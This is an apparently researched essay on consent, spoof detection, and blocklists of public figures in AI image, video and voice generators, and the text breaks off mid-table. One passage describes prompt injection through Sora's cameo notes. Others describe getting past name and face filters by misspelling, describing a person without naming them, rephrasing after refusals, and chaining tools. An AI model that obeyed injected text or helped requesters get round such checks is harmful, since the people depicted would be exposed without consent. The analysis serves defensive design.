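A small error rate offers little protection if the impostor can keep trying. Suppose a spoof passes 2% of the time. It fails 50 independent attempts in a row with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The same formula gives these chances of at least one success for other rates and limits:

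| Chance that one attempt passes | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 7%, NIST's ceiling for presentation attacks | 20% | 52% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 43.1%, the least successful voice clones in Hong and colleagues' test | 82% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A limit of three attempts cuts the overall chance of success from 64% to 6% for a spoof that works on 2% of attempts. The limit barely reduces the voice clones' chances, so a service that relies on voice comparison needs another defence.

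Real attempts aren't fully independent. The table overstates the risk if a check catches a fake because of a fixed flaw, since submitting the same fake again won't help, but understates it if the impostor uses each refusal to improve the fake.

NIST's limits for biometric login still allow many attempts. A system with an adequate liveness check may allow ten failures in a row, then must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, up to 100 attempts in total. At the minimum, these delays add about 45 minutes. A spoof with a 2% chance of passing each attempt would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This is probably tolerable for login, because NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the impostor would also need. A consent check usually has no such second requirement, so it should allow far fewer attempts.

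A strict limit on failed attempts does little harm to honest users if their failures are occasional. At the Brno system's 11.1% refusal rate, about one person in 730 would fail three times in a row if the failures were independent. But someone who kept trying in a dark room, using the worst system in Howard and colleagues' test, would be refused three times in a row about 29% of the time. A service should therefore tell people to find better light before it counts another failure.

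If the service counts failed attempts per account, the requester can get more attempts by opening another account. Counting them per face prevents this, but the service then has to store an embedding of each face that fails, and the requester could lock the colleague out by deliberately failing with her face.

Counting attempts per face also does nothing against a fraudster who doesn't care whose likeness he gets. Trying 50 different people once each gives the same 64% chance of at least one success. To slow him down, the service has to limit attempts by each user, for instance by tying attempts to a payment card or a verified identity. Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, told Ostrovsky that verified sign-ins conflict with the value people in the West place on anonymity.

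## What the consent covers and how it is withdrawn

Suppose the colleague enrols on her own phone and lets her friends put her in their videos. She expects silly dances, but one friend makes a clip in which she endorses a politician she can't stand. The service correctly verified that she had agreed to appear in her friends' videos, but she and her friend had different ideas of what that included.

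The best-known cases come from Sora's first weeks in October 2025. Jake Paul, an influencer and boxer, let anyone use his cameo. Clips showed him giving makeup tutorials, shoplifting from Taco Bell and robbing a 7-Eleven, according to Scientific American's *Jake Paul’s Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace*. Tangermann's *Jake Paul Invites Users to Fake Him on Sora* describes others in which he came out as gay. In a TikTok video, Paul clumsily put on makeup as he threatened to sue people who spread such clips. The next day he announced that he was an OpenAI investor and that the clips had drawn more than a billion views in six days.

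Paul's case is weak evidence of harm because he makes his living from attention and had a stake in the company. His partner, whose permission nobody needed, did object to the clips. The streamer IShowSpeed had also opened his likeness to everyone, but he seemed less amused than Paul. During a livestream, he watched clips of himself, complained that they looked too real, and regretted making his likeness public.

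Sam Altman did the same with his own cameo, and users made videos of him stealing content and computer chips, according to PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025). Altman was still surprised that people didn't want their cameos to say offensive things, Creative Bloq reports. Sora's original settings let users choose who had access to their likeness but gave them almost no control over what those people did with it, as 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* points out.

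### The controls in Sora and Gemini

Sora users could keep a cameo to themselves, share it with friends or open it to everyone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Blocking an account also stopped it from using their character. Google introduced sharing for Gemini avatars a year later, according to *Google makes Gemini's AI avatars social* (Priyadarshini, 30 October 2026). The avatar's owner enters a person's Gmail address, and that person accepts or declines. Google describes no option to share with everyone, so a Gemini user can't easily end up in Paul's position.

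The default for a consent setting matters as much as the options it offers. Italiano (2026) reports in *Instagram Opted All Public Users Into Unpopular AI Photo Feature* that in July 2026 Meta opted all public Instagram accounts into a feature that let anyone generate images of the account holder. People could turn it off, but leaving a setting on isn't consent if the person has never heard of it.

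Sora eventually let users write their own restrictions on how their likeness could be used. It also offered a stricter mode that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. Google's instructions for sharing an avatar include no setting for purpose, so the colleague can choose which friends use hers but can't rule out political uses. Google's general content rules still apply, though they won't reflect her own objections.

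Gemini lets the owner set an expiry date for each recipient. If the colleague shares her avatar for a birthday video, she can set the permission to end a week later, so she doesn't have to remember to revoke it. Sora users could revoke access at any time, but OpenAI doesn't mention expiry dates.

Sora let enrolled people see every video of themselves, including drafts, and Google describes no similar feature. This is probably the most important difference between the two, because people have no reason to withdraw permission over a video they don't know about. But people could review a Sora video only after it was generated, so the user who made it would already have seen it and could have recorded the screen.

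Withdrawing consent may not remove existing copies. If the colleague removes a friend's access to her Gemini avatar, he can't make new images or videos with it, but he keeps the old ones. On Sora, she could delete the videos themselves, but not copies saved elsewhere.

| | Sora characters (closed April 2026) | Gemini avatars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Owner, friends or everyone | Named Google users who accept |
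| Purposes | Written restrictions and a stricter mode | No setting described |
| Until when | Until revoked | Until revoked or an optional expiry date |
| Review | Owner sees all videos, including drafts | None described |
| Existing videos | Owner can delete them | They remain |

There is a reasonable argument for Google's rule. If four friends make a video together and one later withdraws consent, deleting it means the other three lose a video they wanted. A small business that paid for an advert needs to know that the presenter can't have it deleted next month. These arguments are much weaker for an unpublished draft, or for a clip that the person shown never saw and would have refused. A service could delete those on request and make it harder to delete videos that the person had approved.

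Old videos also make it easier to get around a withdrawal. A friend who has kept a good clip of the colleague can upload it as reference material to another service, which may have no record that she withdrew consent.

### Limits written as text

OpenAI added the written restrictions about a week after Sora's launch. Users typed them as ordinary sentences, such as "Don't let me say this word", according to Mashable (2025).

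A few days earlier, Willison (2025) had described a problem with a similar text box, where users could write notes about their cameo's appearance. Sora seemed to paste those notes into the prompt of anyone who used the cameo. The developer Theo Browne wrote in his notes that every character speaks Spanish and knows no English, and the instruction overrode a video's dialogue. He got another odd result by writing that everyone except him should be under three feet tall.

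This is called prompt injection. Text that should only have described Browne changed other parts of someone else's video. The requester can exploit the same weakness to get around the depicted person's restrictions. If the service pastes "no political commentary" beside his prompt, the model receives one block of text and has no reliable way to tell whose instructions take priority. He could describe the speech as a comedy sketch, or never mention politics and have her praise a candidate's tax plan. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's later restrictions worked the same way as the appearance notes.

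Ordinary software can enforce limits on access outside the prompt. Before the model generates anything, the software can check whether the requester's account is on the colleague's list and whether the permission has expired. If either check fails, the model never receives her recording, however the prompt is worded.

Limits on purpose are harder to enforce because some system has to judge what a video means. A service can give the script and the finished video to a separate classifier whose rules the requester can't edit, but it will still make mistakes. Suppose the colleague's friends request 200 clips in a year, and 10 of them break her rule about politics. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly refuses 3% of the other clips would let one bad clip through and refuse about six harmless ones. If she can review drafts, she might catch the bad clip.

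A fixed option, such as Sora's stricter mode, is also easier to test than a restriction that a user types. The company can try thousands of prompts against one rule that applies to many users, but it can't do this for every typed restriction.

### Consent to outputs nobody can foresee

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that the problem goes deeper than poor settings. Their argument about the scope of consent can be set out like this:

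1. Consent is valid only if the person is informed, agrees freely and is capable of deciding.
2. To be informed, she needs a reasonable understanding of what could result.
3. A generative model can produce endless outputs from one person's data, and even its developers can't predict them all.
4. Therefore, when she hands over her data, she can't give informed consent to everything the model might produce.

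Few people would dispute the standard for valid consent, which comes from medical ethics, and nobody can list all of a model's possible outputs. The argument therefore depends on how much foresight a "reasonable understanding" requires. A patient doesn't know exactly how an operation will go, but knows what the surgeon will attempt and the main risks. Similarly, if the colleague agrees to dance clips that only her friends will see, she can't picture each one but has a fair idea of what to expect. Someone who lets any user make any video has no such idea, so the argument is much stronger against Paul's permission than against hers.

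Pistilli and Trevelin also argue that consent should be reversible, but that once a model has trained on a person's data, a developer can't cleanly remove the data's influence without retraining. The outputs also spread and may become training data for later models. Developers can partly address this by dividing the training data into pieces, which lets them remove a person's data more selectively, but this is expensive for large models and doesn't recall outputs already generated.

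This argument applies fully to a film star whose face a model learned in training, but less to an avatar made from a stored recording. The service can delete the recording, and Google mostly keeps such recordings out of training. The old videos remain a problem in both cases.

Their last argument is that consent can undermine the autonomy it is meant to protect. The colleague exercises control when she agrees to a synthetic version of herself, but that version may say things she rejects and change how other people treat her. People also limit their later freedom when they sign a long contract, for example, and this doesn't make their consent worthless. But the argument is a good reason to make withdrawal easy.

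If the service waits to ask for consent until it has a finished draft, the colleague can watch the clip instead of having to foresee what it will show. But reviewing 200 clips a year at a minute each would take her more than three hours, and people who get many requests tend to start approving them without looking. A sensible compromise would be standing permission for a narrow kind of clip, such as dances shared among friends, with separate approval for everything else.

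Even then, she can't foresee what happens to a clip after she approves it. Someone can cut it to four seconds and add a misleading caption. Scientific American warns that selective editing can harm people who consented to a digital copy. Contracts may help professionals a little. The American performers' union SAG-AFTRA has agreements with the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how much these agreements protect actors.

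### Checking each request against recorded terms

Wiebke Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose a way to automate conditional consent in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. Their system would handle a request as follows:

1. A "User Intent Agent" reads the prompt, works out what the user wants, and picks out any specific people or creative works.
2. An "Opt-in Agent" determines which of them have associated rights and looks them up in a "Consent Registry", a database of the terms that rights holders have set.
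3. The registry returns the terms. If it has no entry for a person or work, the system treats that as a refusal.
4. The Opt-in Agent compares the request with the terms. If the request meets all of them, generation goes ahead and the system logs it. Otherwise, the user gets an explanation and help with changing the request.

The terms can distinguish between parts of a prompt. A descriptor is the main material, such as a song. A transformation changes that material, for instance by putting it in another singer's voice. Qualifiers cover details such as quality, audience and purpose. A singer could therefore allow people to use her voice but not to combine it with other artists' songs. She could also set a time limit, change or revoke her terms, and see reports of who had queried them.

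The paper's example uses terms from a pilot partnership between the musician Grimes, the company CreateSafe and the music distributor TuneCore. A user asks for a version of "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. The system checks the registry for both the song and Grimes. The song isn't there, which is enough to block the request. Grimes is, but her terms also rule it out because they allow her voice only with the user's own original material. The user could still upload a song they had written and recorded themselves and have Grimes's voice sing it.

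This is a worked example, not a test of a finished system. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately software could verify such terms, and that people may try to game it. Both agents must correctly interpret what the requester wrote, so prompt injection is a risk here too. Once an agent has labelled the parts of a request, ordinary code could make the final comparison, but a wrong label would still produce a wrong answer. For example, the system would need a way to detect that a song the user called original was a cover.

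The design has a larger gap for the colleague because it treats a photo supplied by the user as original material and assumes consent for it. The system would refuse a request that named her, since the registry would return no result, but it could accept a photo of her taken by the requester without checking for her consent. To close this gap, the system would have to run a face comparison before treating the photo as the requester's own material. Terms on purpose and audience have a similar weakness, because the requester can say a video is for a private party and then post it publicly.

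The log could make withdrawal more useful because it would record which outputs used the person's likeness and track later downloads and distribution. If she revoked her consent, the service could use those records to find earlier videos and delete its own copies, or at least notify the people who made them, though the proposal doesn't require it to do either.

### Registries and licences across services

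The colleague's settings in Gemini don't apply to another company's service. A shared registry could let her state her terms once, and any generator that joined would have to look them up.

It isn't settled who should run a registry. A government could reach ordinary people and connect the registry to official identity documents, but it would then hold a sensitive database of faces. Unions and talent agencies already negotiate for performers, and the Hollywood agency CAA stores scans of its clients' faces, bodies and voices, but the colleague has no agent. Hutiri and colleagues list ownership, differences between national laws, and the need for industry support among the unsolved problems.

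A generator could look up a name in the registry, although many people share names. For a photograph, it could compute an embedding and search for similar faces. With a false match rate of one in a million, each search of a registry of 10 million people would return about 10 wrong people on average. It would be more reliable for the requester to supply a licence code from the colleague. The generator would then compare the photograph only with the face registered under that code, and check the terms and expiry date.

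The registry has to establish that each person is registering their own face. It could combine a live enrolment with an identity document, though each has the weaknesses already described. An impostor could do more harm here than at a single service, because registering the colleague's face once would let them authorise videos of her everywhere. A genuine withdrawal would also take effect everywhere, but it would be immediate only if generators checked the registry before fulfilling each request. If they stored the results for 24 hours, they could keep making videos of her for up to a day after she withdrew consent.

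Few companies that run generators have much reason to do this voluntarily. OpenAI's description of Sora characters and Google's instructions for Gemini avatars mention only permissions inside their own products, with no outside registry. Similar signals on the web have a discouraging record. Hutiri and colleagues compare ten schemes, including robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. Studies they cite found that crawlers complied less often with stricter instructions, and that some falsely identified themselves as crawlers with more access. Most of these schemes also apply to a website or file, so they don't carry over to a photograph of the colleague once a requester has saved it.

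Payment might persuade more companies to take part. Scientific American describes a possible market in which people set terms and prices for their likeness and earn money from each use. Altman had announced plans to make money from cameos, and in 2023 Grimes offered to split royalties equally with anyone who made a successful song with her AI voice. A market gives generators a reason to honour licences for faces that customers will pay for, but it does much less to help the colleague, who mainly wants people not to use her face.

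### Estates and agents

Dead people can't enrol, so someone else has to decide for them. Three weeks after Sora's launch, OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. following a complaint from his estate. Users had made clips of King stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to Michigan Public (2025). OpenAI said that authorised representatives or estate owners could ask it not to use a person's likeness (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*).

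Sora required living people to opt in, but it let users depict dead historical figures until somebody objected. One reason for the difference is free speech, since films and satire have long portrayed historical figures without their families' approval. The law journal article *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* discusses OpenAI's attempt to balance that interest against families' wishes. It also quotes a view that the First Amendment presumptively protects deepfakes in the US, though governments can probably restrict some of them. The opt-out rule works best for people like King, whose estate was organised enough to notice the clips and complain.

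A service that accepts requests from representatives has to check their authority as well as their identity. A passport shows who an agent is, but not whether the performer still employs them or has allowed them to license a synthetic voice. Heirs can disagree, and the person who inherits the copyrights may not be the closest relative. Wrongly blocking a likeness inconveniences some users until the service corrects it, whereas wrongly licensing one can permanently attribute to someone words they never said. It would therefore make sense to let any close relative block a dead person's likeness, but to require clear legal authority for a licence.

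For living performers, the safest arrangement is for an agent to negotiate the terms and the performer to confirm them in person. China's draft rules would similarly require separate consent from each performer. The licence should also have an end date, so that a service doesn't keep generating a performer's voice on the authority of an agent they dismissed years ago.

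## Refusing to depict public figures

A service can keep a list of well-known people and refuse any request to depict them, whoever is asking. An agent or estate therefore cannot license a famous person's likeness to such a service. In January 2024, OpenAI promised that its DALL-E image generator would decline to depict real people, including election candidates. But before that year's European elections, Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* found that two of the largest providers were not following safeguards they had recently announced.

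### Prompts, uploads and outputs

A refusal system can step in at three stages. At the first, it checks the prompt against a blocklist of names, and a language model can also look for descriptions of a famous person. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the first version of Sora also rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures before the text reached the video model. A user who asked for a particular senator might therefore get a video of someone else.

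At the second stage, the system inspects any photograph the requester uploads. It can compute an embedding of the face and compare it with a gallery of listed people. OpenAI also had a model examine the prompt and the upload together, since two harmless inputs can be harmful in combination, such as a portrait of a senator and the prompt "he takes the envelope of cash".

The last stage checks the finished picture or video before the user sees it. The 2024 version of Sora scanned one frame per second for deceptive election content. At that rate, a shot lasting half a second has an even chance of falling between two scanned frames. Sora 2 added checks on audio transcripts, but a transcript contains only the words, so it can't be used to identify the speaker's voice.

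OpenAI describes the same three stages for ChatGPT Images 2.0, its image generator from April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* builds on them for the September version. OpenAI doesn't mention a gallery of famous faces in either description, so it may rely on classifiers that evaluate the request as a whole.

Sora also made an exception for public figures who opted in through a cameo. Such an exception should apply only to videos made with the cameo. If OpenAI had taken Sam Altman off a list of blocked faces, anyone could have uploaded a photograph of him and bypassed the limits he had set on his cameo.

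### Ways around a list

A blocklist that looks for exact names misses "Bryan Cranstn", a name in another alphabet, or one with a space in the middle, and the image model may still generate the intended person's likeness. The service can block near-matches too, but then it refuses more requests for pictures of ordinary people. Exact matching already blocks a user who wants a birthday picture of an uncle called Michael Jordan.

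A requester can also leave out the name. A language model checking the prompt would probably flag "the actor who played the chemistry teacher in Breaking Bad" as a reference to Cranston. It might not flag "a bald man with a goatee and a black hat standing beside a camper van in the desert", but a video model trained on clips of the show could still generate Cranston's face from that description.

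Persistent users can find a filter's limits. Before the first version of Sora launched, outside testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 generations. Over many attempts, they worked out which words triggered the safeguards and rephrased their prompts to avoid them. They also uploaded the most worrying result as the starting point for something worse.

The service's list doesn't include people who became famous after it was made. The model may also be unable to produce such a person's likeness from a name alone. In a 2025 test described below, Grok and Meta AI both tried to depict Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but neither produced an accurate likeness. A reference photograph removes this accidental protection, so the service has to keep its list current.

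| What the requester does | Name filter | Face match on the upload | Face match on the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspells the name | Often misses it | Nothing to check | Can catch it |
| Describes the person without a name | Misses it unless a model interprets the prompt | Nothing to check | Can catch it |
| Uploads a photograph and gives no name | Nothing to read | Can catch it | Can catch it |
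| Uploads a photograph of a lookalike | Nothing to read | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Depicts someone who became famous last week | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Checking the output covers the most cases, because the face has to appear there no matter how the requester asked for it. It is also the most expensive check, because the service has by then paid to generate the video.

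### Comparing one face with thousands

Every face in a gallery is another chance to mistake an ordinary person for a famous one. Let *f* be the false match rate for a single comparison and *N* the number of people in the gallery. The colleague, who isn't listed, avoids a false match with one stored face with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, she avoids all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance that the software wrongly matches her with somebody is therefore:

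1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* is one in a million and *N* is 10,000, this is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. When the result is small, it is close to *N* times *f*.

| False match rate per comparison | 1,000 people listed | 10,000 people listed | 100,000 people listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

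The bottom row uses the false match rate that NIST accepts for logging in. That rate is adequate for comparing two faces but too high to be useful for searching a long list.

Suppose a service receives a million photographs a day and 2% of them show a listed person. If it catches 95% of those, it correctly refuses 19,000. If it also wrongly matches 1% of the other 980,000 to someone on the list, it refuses another 9,800, so about one refusal in three is a mistake.

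The comparisons aren't actually independent. A woman who looks like a well-known actress will match her in photograph after photograph, while most people never match anyone. The 1% is therefore closer to one person in 100 being refused almost every time than to everyone being refused one time in 100. Trying again does little for her, though it helps when a service compares just two faces.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the people on the list. NIST's one-to-one tests give a rough idea of this trade-off. With good photographs, the median algorithm missed under 1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, so a gallery of 10,000 would work tolerably well. With kiosk pictures, it missed about 13% even at a false match rate of one in 100,000. At that setting, a gallery of 10,000 would wrongly match about 9.5% of unlisted people and miss about one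 in eight listed people.

A requester can also try many pictures, because politicians have thousands of photographs online. If each picture independently has a 13% chance of getting past the check, a requester who tries ten has about a 75% chance of finding one that works.

### Blocked voices

A service can keep a gallery of voices in the same way. ElevenLabs announced a list of "no-go voices" in 2024, starting with candidates in national elections in the US and UK. Speechify seems to have had no effective equivalent when testers from the Consumer Federation of America cloned Joe Biden's voice.

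Voice comparison is less accurate than face comparison, so lists of blocked voices have to be short. The threshold PatientDesk chose for its Turkish cloning service accepts about 1 impostor in 220. With a list of 100 voices, that threshold would wrongly flag 37% of ordinary speakers. A threshold that accepts 1 impostor in 10,000 would wrongly flag 1% with the same list, or 9.5% with a list of 1,000.

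A service can check either the generated voice or the uploaded recording against its blocklist. Many of the clones in Hong and colleagues' test matched the real speaker. Such matches would fool a consent check, but they would let a blocklist catch the clones. The blocklist would still miss the clones that didn't match. Checking the uploaded recording should work better, because it is usually the politician's real voice. But a requester can hire an impressionist, and a video model can produce a famous voice without an uploaded recording.

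### Bryan Cranston on Sora

Despite Sora 2's launch ban on real people who hadn't opted in, users had made videos with Cranston's face and voice within weeks.

Cranston took the matter to his union. On 20 October 2025 SAG-AFTRA (2025) published a joint statement with Cranston, OpenAI, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association. The statement confirms that the opt-in policy had been in place from the start and describes the videos as unintentional. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its guardrails, and promised to act quickly on complaints. All the parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress against unauthorised digital replicas.

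The statement doesn't explain which filter failed, how often, or how OpenAI fixed it. The company's own evaluation gave little warning because it included results for categories such as nudity, violence and political persuasion, but none for how reliably Sora refused to depict named public figures.

Cranston also had a union and an agency to take up his case. But SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argued that rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material, MPR News (2025) reported.

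The statement promised that "all artists, performers, and individuals" would have the right to decide whether Sora could simulate them. Five months later, OpenAI began accepting photographs of users' friends and relatives based only on the user's word that those people had consented, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

### Dead public figures

Sora users made videos of many dead public figures besides Martin Luther King Jr., including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, according to Michigan Public. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* notes that other famous historical figures stayed available when OpenAI paused King's likeness on 16 October 2025.

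In *Forgiveness Before Permission*, Rosenberg objects that OpenAI's opt-out for estates leaves families to search the internet for misuse that the company could have prevented. A list of blocked figures that grows through complaints will always miss the first videos, and in King's case there were enough of them to make news.

But a ban on all dead figures would be hard to define and would refuse a lot of harmless work. A history teacher might want a short scene with Abraham Lincoln, who has no close living relatives it could upset. California law gives heirs control of a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death, which is one possible cutoff. A service could refuse to depict people who died in the last 70 years unless the estate agrees, and allow the rest. Someone would still have to record dates of death, and the service would still need a content rule to block racist videos of long-dead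 figures.

### How often services refuse

The most direct test comes from the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), it asked six image and video generators to place 15 well-known people at the scene of a protest:

- Grok refused none of them.
- Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift.
- ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris.
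- Gemini had been among the most restrictive, but after an update that month it made realistic images of Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo.
- Sora made no video of a person unless the prompt tagged their cameo.

The test used one fairly neutral scene, so a tool that allowed it might still refuse a bribery scene. Sora's clean result seems to conflict with the Cranston videos, but OpenAI had been tightening its rules in the days before the article appeared, which may fully explain the difference. The sample was also small. If the testers made one attempt per person, a filter that failed 18% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of blocking all 15.

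OpenAI's tools refused much more often in older tests. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) got leading image generators to produce election disinformation in 41% of cases. Verdict reported that ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about candidates, while Midjourney produced disinformation in 65% of its test runs. In an early NewsGuard test of 20 false news stories, Grok produced usable images for 16, Midjourney for nine and DALL-E for two.

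By October 2026 OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rule on public figures. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new image generator produced false, disparaging images of midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The rise from 10% in NewsGuard's earlier test isn't a clean measure of the change, because the two tests used different subjects. But it is too large to attribute entirely to the prompts, given that OpenAI loosened the rule between the tests.

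That same month, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, repeated a spring test of six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real safety improvements at only one company. That company was apparently OpenAI, since *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) praises ChatGPT for answering prompts about election fraud with cartoons, where it had sometimes made realistic fakes before. The Brennan Center asked for scenes and documents, such as ballot tampering and fake government memos, while NewsGuard asked for candidates. OpenAI may well have improved on scenes and documents but not on candidates.

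Ahmed also describes refusals that were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image tool, made a picture of someone tampering with mail but left out the ballots. Gemini added them when the testers uploaded the picture. The same method should work with people. A requester could make a scene with a stranger in one tool and add a senator's face in another.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of how often video and voice tools refuse requests to imitate a long list of named people. Without one, outsiders learn about failures mainly from people like Cranston who notice them.

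### Satire, news and the power to say no

The case for a blanket refusal is partly practical. A company can write the rule in one line and measure how often its system follows it, and moderators don't have to decide whether a depiction is meant as a joke. A convincing fake released the night before an election may also do damage before anyone can correct it.

The main objection to refusing is that public figures are the people others most need to be able to mock and criticise. Consent is a poor test for satire, because few targets would give it. In *AI-Dictatorship*, Bryxí (2026) complains that five AI models refused to draw Elon Musk with a damaged prefrontal cortex, which was meant as satire. This is one prompt from one columnist, and the models may have refused because of the medical insinuation rather than Musk's likeness. But a filter that refused every picture of Musk would also block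 much gentler cartoons.

News and history raise similar problems. An editor may want to illustrate a court hearing that no camera recorded, and a documentary maker may want to reconstruct a private meeting. Both professions have long used actors and artists without asking the people depicted.

In March 2025 OpenAI switched to an opt-out for depictions of public figures in its image generator. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company didn't want to judge who was "important enough" to deserve protection. The opt-out avoids that judgement, but it lets politicians block satire and doesn't protect people who don't know about it. OpenAI also has to check that whoever submits the opt-out form is the person it names or an authorised representative.

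In the US, the First Amendment restricts governments, so OpenAI can refuse any request to depict a public figure, but lawmakers have less freedom to restrict such depictions. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that speech doesn't lose protection just because it is false, and a federal judge has struck down a California law on political deepfakes. Company rules therefore matter more than they would if legislators could easily write their own.

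One compromise is to allow obvious caricature and refuse realistic fakes. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, posted videos of a cartoonish JD Vance that nobody could mistake for news footage. But a realistic fake isn't always deceptive. In January 2026 Senator John Cornyn posted a fake video of his primary opponent, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog", which The Texas Tribune (2026) described as more sophisticated than other AI ads in the race. The video carried no disclosure, but few voters can have taken it literally.

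### The 2026 midterm advertisements

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The total covers more than deepfakes, because the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) also counts ads with other AI visuals.

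The examples in Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, show how much the ads differ:

- In Georgia, an ad showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, to mock his reported campaign spending on hair and makeup.
- In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign showed James Talarico drawing on a Bible with crayon and reciting a version of Genesis with six genders.
- In Michigan, a political group put Abdul El-Sayed into an invented family photograph with a podcaster and four women in niqabs. The ad disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud.
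- In Pennsylvania, an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro announced that AI had made the ad, then accused himself of fast-tracking data centres after accepting $5 million from their backers.

A blanket filter would block all four. It would also block Andrew Cuomo's 2025 ad, in which he used AI to show himself driving a subway train, unless the service let him opt in. A consent rule would allow Cuomo's ad and block the rest, including the Ossoff ad, which makes a recognisable joke about something his campaign reportedly did.

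A rule against deception would need finer judgement. The Ossoff scene is exaggerated, and viewers would probably take it that way. The El-Sayed photograph looks like evidence of a real event, and a viewer who half-watches the ad may remember the picture and forget the label. The Shapiro ad includes a disclosure that it is artificial but mixes an invented confession with a factual claim about donations. A classifier could detect a candidate's face in any of these far more reliably than it could identify which were fair.

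Disclosure is the usual legal answer. Solender counts 27 states that require some form of it and four that prohibit certain political deepfakes. Disclosure hasn't worked very well so far. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Bans can also leave most of a campaign uncovered. Texas prohibits political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and the group Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads mocking Talarico almost six months before the vote, according to PolitiFact.

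Stricter filters might not have stopped many of these ads. By 11 October campaigns had spent $137 million on 220 of them, or about $620,000 each. Anyone with that much money for airtime can pay a specialist to find a tool that doesn't refuse. Filters probably have more effect on volunteers who want to make a clip in ten minutes, some of whom may be satirists.

The list would also have to be long. One of the ads targeted Zach Dembo, a Democratic candidate for a House seat in Kentucky, who would be on few lists of celebrities. Two candidates for each of the 435 House seats make 870 names, before adding senators, governors and local races, and a service would have to update the list after every primary. Because so many of the ads came from one side, a company that introduced such a filter mid-campaign would also have been accused of favouring the other side.

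### Rules at the major services

This section describes how the main services treat public figures, based on published rules and test results. Some of the results are a year old, and companies change these rules often.

| Service | Latest evidence on public figures |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT images | Depicts them unless they opt out (2025 rule); made disparaging images of candidates in 80% of cases in NewsGuard's test (October 2026) |
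| Gemini | Made realistic images of several politicians and celebrities (October 2025) |
| Meta AI | Refused one of 15 figures (October 2025) |
| Grok | Refused none of 15 (October 2025) |
| Seedance | Blocks uploads of celebrity faces and admits real people through a liveness check (2026) |
| Sora | Required living people to opt in at launch; closed in April 2026 |

OpenAI had opposite rules on depicting public figures in two of its products during 2025. It justified the difference by citing the realism of video and audio, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes the same reasoning in a later update. The argument has some merit because a fabricated speech can mislead people in ways a still picture can't. But someone can make a realistic portrait of a senator with a permissive image generator and then upload it to a video tool,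 so a strict rule for video still depends on checking faces at upload.

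## Protection for people who are not famous

Filters that detect a senator's name or face don't protect a requester's colleague. Typing her name wouldn't help the image model produce her likeness, so the requester has no reason to include it, and her face isn't in any gallery of famous faces. The service receives only a photograph of a woman it can't identify and a description of what she should do. The requester can easily copy that photograph from the staff page or a group chat.

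The service can't rely on complaints either, because the colleague may never see a clip that is shared only in a group chat she isn't in. It therefore needs a rule for faces it doesn't recognise.

### Four rules for an unknown face

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of her grandmother's birthday party. She asks for a clip in which the five people at the table, four adults and a toddler, blow out the candles. Meanwhile, the requester uploads the colleague's holiday photograph and asks for a picture of her in underwear. Four possible rules handle these requests as follows:

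| Rule | Birthday photograph | The colleague in underwear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block every realistic face | Refused | Refused |
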